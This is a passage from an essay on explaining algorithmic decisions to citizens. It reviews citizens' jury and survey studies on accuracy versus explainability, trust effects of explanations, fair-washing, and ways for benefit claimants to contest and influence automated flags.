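Equal treatment is the part of a complaint that citizens most depend on others to check, because their own file doesn't show how other people were treated. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula and the value assigned to each factor, and also to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let CK check whether the company had applied the rule it described. But such a list may contain other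 people's personal data, so under the Court's ruling an authority or a judge would have to examine it first.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

Some early studies asked whether the public would accept less accurate decisions in return for explanations. The best known, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), reports on two British citizens' juries that met in February 2019. Each had 18 members who broadly resembled the population of England. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios, then voted for one of three imaginary systems for each scenario. The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors.

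| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts | Called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the health scenarios, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they doubted there was one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less. A rejected applicant could also learn from feedback. In criminal justice, some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all, and they wanted people to be able to find bias and challenge it.

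One group of jurors compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That argument is more persuasive for the patient who gets the kidney than for the one who does not. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. Witnesses in the health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other two scenarios the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not from applicants or defendants.

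*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was for AI to be explainable, even if it was accurate, in each of 20 uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided and AI that only advised. In samples representative of the American and British populations by age, gender and race, the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. In both, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and almost 0.6 points higher where the AI allocated something scarce.

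When people had to choose between accuracy and interpretability, however, they put accuracy first, especially where the stakes were high and resources were scarce. They had also valued interpretability most under these conditions. The juries' votes on health fit this pattern, but their votes on criminal justice do not, even though a person's liberty is a very high stake. The jurors' comments suggest that people may give up the reasons for a decision in exchange for accuracy only if they believe that the accuracy figure measures something real. A stroke scan has a right answer, but one juror dismissed accuracy in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway".

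Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a universal right to an explanation may not match what citizens want. The votes support this only weakly, because the jurors were choosing a system in advance as members of the public, while a right to an explanation protects someone who has already had a bad result. Knowing that 31 of 36 people preferred accuracy would not have helped CK. Both studies also forced a choice that developers do not always face, since an interpretable model is sometimes just as accurate.

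Both studies also predate ChatGPT. A more recent survey in *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should reason more like people, removed the trade-off by telling participants that the systems were equally accurate. For both self-driving cars and kidney allocation, participants' first choice was an AI that reasoned like a human, was easy to understand and could be modified. Their top three choices were all easy to understand. The earlier results therefore show only that most people would not accept more failed transplants in order to understand an AI that allocates kidneys, not that they are indifferent to understanding it.

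### Trust that an explanation has not earned

Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) tested whether two parts of transparency, access to the algorithm and an explanation of the result, make citizens trust a decision. It used two invented cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had the stronger effect on trust, and some of that trust extended to the official who made the decision. The effects were not consistent across the two cases.

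Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the work in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanation again increased trust, but this time access mattered too. So an office that publishes its formula without explaining any flags would be unwise to expect much trust, though publication may still help.

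In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) ran two representative survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. The explanations covered the procedure, the rationale, or what people could do to get the result they wanted. Every kind increased trust, and people who received an explanation were also more likely to follow the advice. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

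If that is right, an office could win trust with an explanation that is empty or false. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, warn of "fair-washing", in which a developer tries several explanation methods and presents the one that did not detect bias. As consultants, they had also seen clients prefer a simple explanation to the more accurate model behind it, because the explanation confirmed what the clients already believed. They conclude that trust should come from rigorous testing rather than from explanations.

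This proposal has the same limit as computational reliabilism, since good test results cannot reveal a mistake in one person's file. The notice deserves trust because it names facts that the claimant can check.

Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works, and counting who objects would be a better one. Suppose 100 flagged claimants have a mistake in their file and 100 do not, and a vague letter leads 10 in each group to object. A friendly but empty explanation might reduce this to 5 in each group, and a trust survey would show an improvement. A good notice might raise objections to 60 among claimants with a mistake and leave them at 10 among the rest. These figures are invented, but an office could collect real ones from its own complaints.

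### Influence as well as information

A claimant who fully understands why a system flagged them may still be unable to change the rule behind the flag. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) that most explanations of AI are too technical for the public, cover only the model and give people no way to act. They call transparency meaningful if it is feasible to produce, connects to people's lives and supports action.

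One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs. The site kept workers apart, so they could not warn one another about bad clients. Researchers built a tool called Turkopticon that let workers share reviews of clients, and the workers used it to press for better jobs. Benefit claimants could gain in a similar way by comparing notices. If 30 people with lost documents found that they had all sent them in January, they would have evidence of a backlog in the post room and not just individual complaints.

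Surveys suggest that the public wants some control over AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including Brazil, China, Germany and the United States, in which people compared invented proposals for regulation. They tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation. People can hold these views without wanting a personal role, such as attending a meeting about a benefits formula.

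Citizens' juries are one way to give people a role, and the British juries' findings informed official guidance on explaining AI decisions. But *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a study of citizen juries on AI, finds that although juries can include people's own experience, organisers may define the problem too narrowly and discourage other ways of thinking about it. In the British vote, for example, jurors could choose between three automated systems, but a juror who wanted a police officer to make the decision could not vote for that.

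The benefits office could ask a panel of claimants and other residents a more open question, such as whether address changes should count at all. It would have to act on the answer or publish its reasons for refusing. Otherwise, the panel would have no more influence than someone reading the formula on the website. A panel can also get things wrong: most residents rarely move, so they might keep an input that burdens people who move often. Those people would still need their own right to contest a flag.
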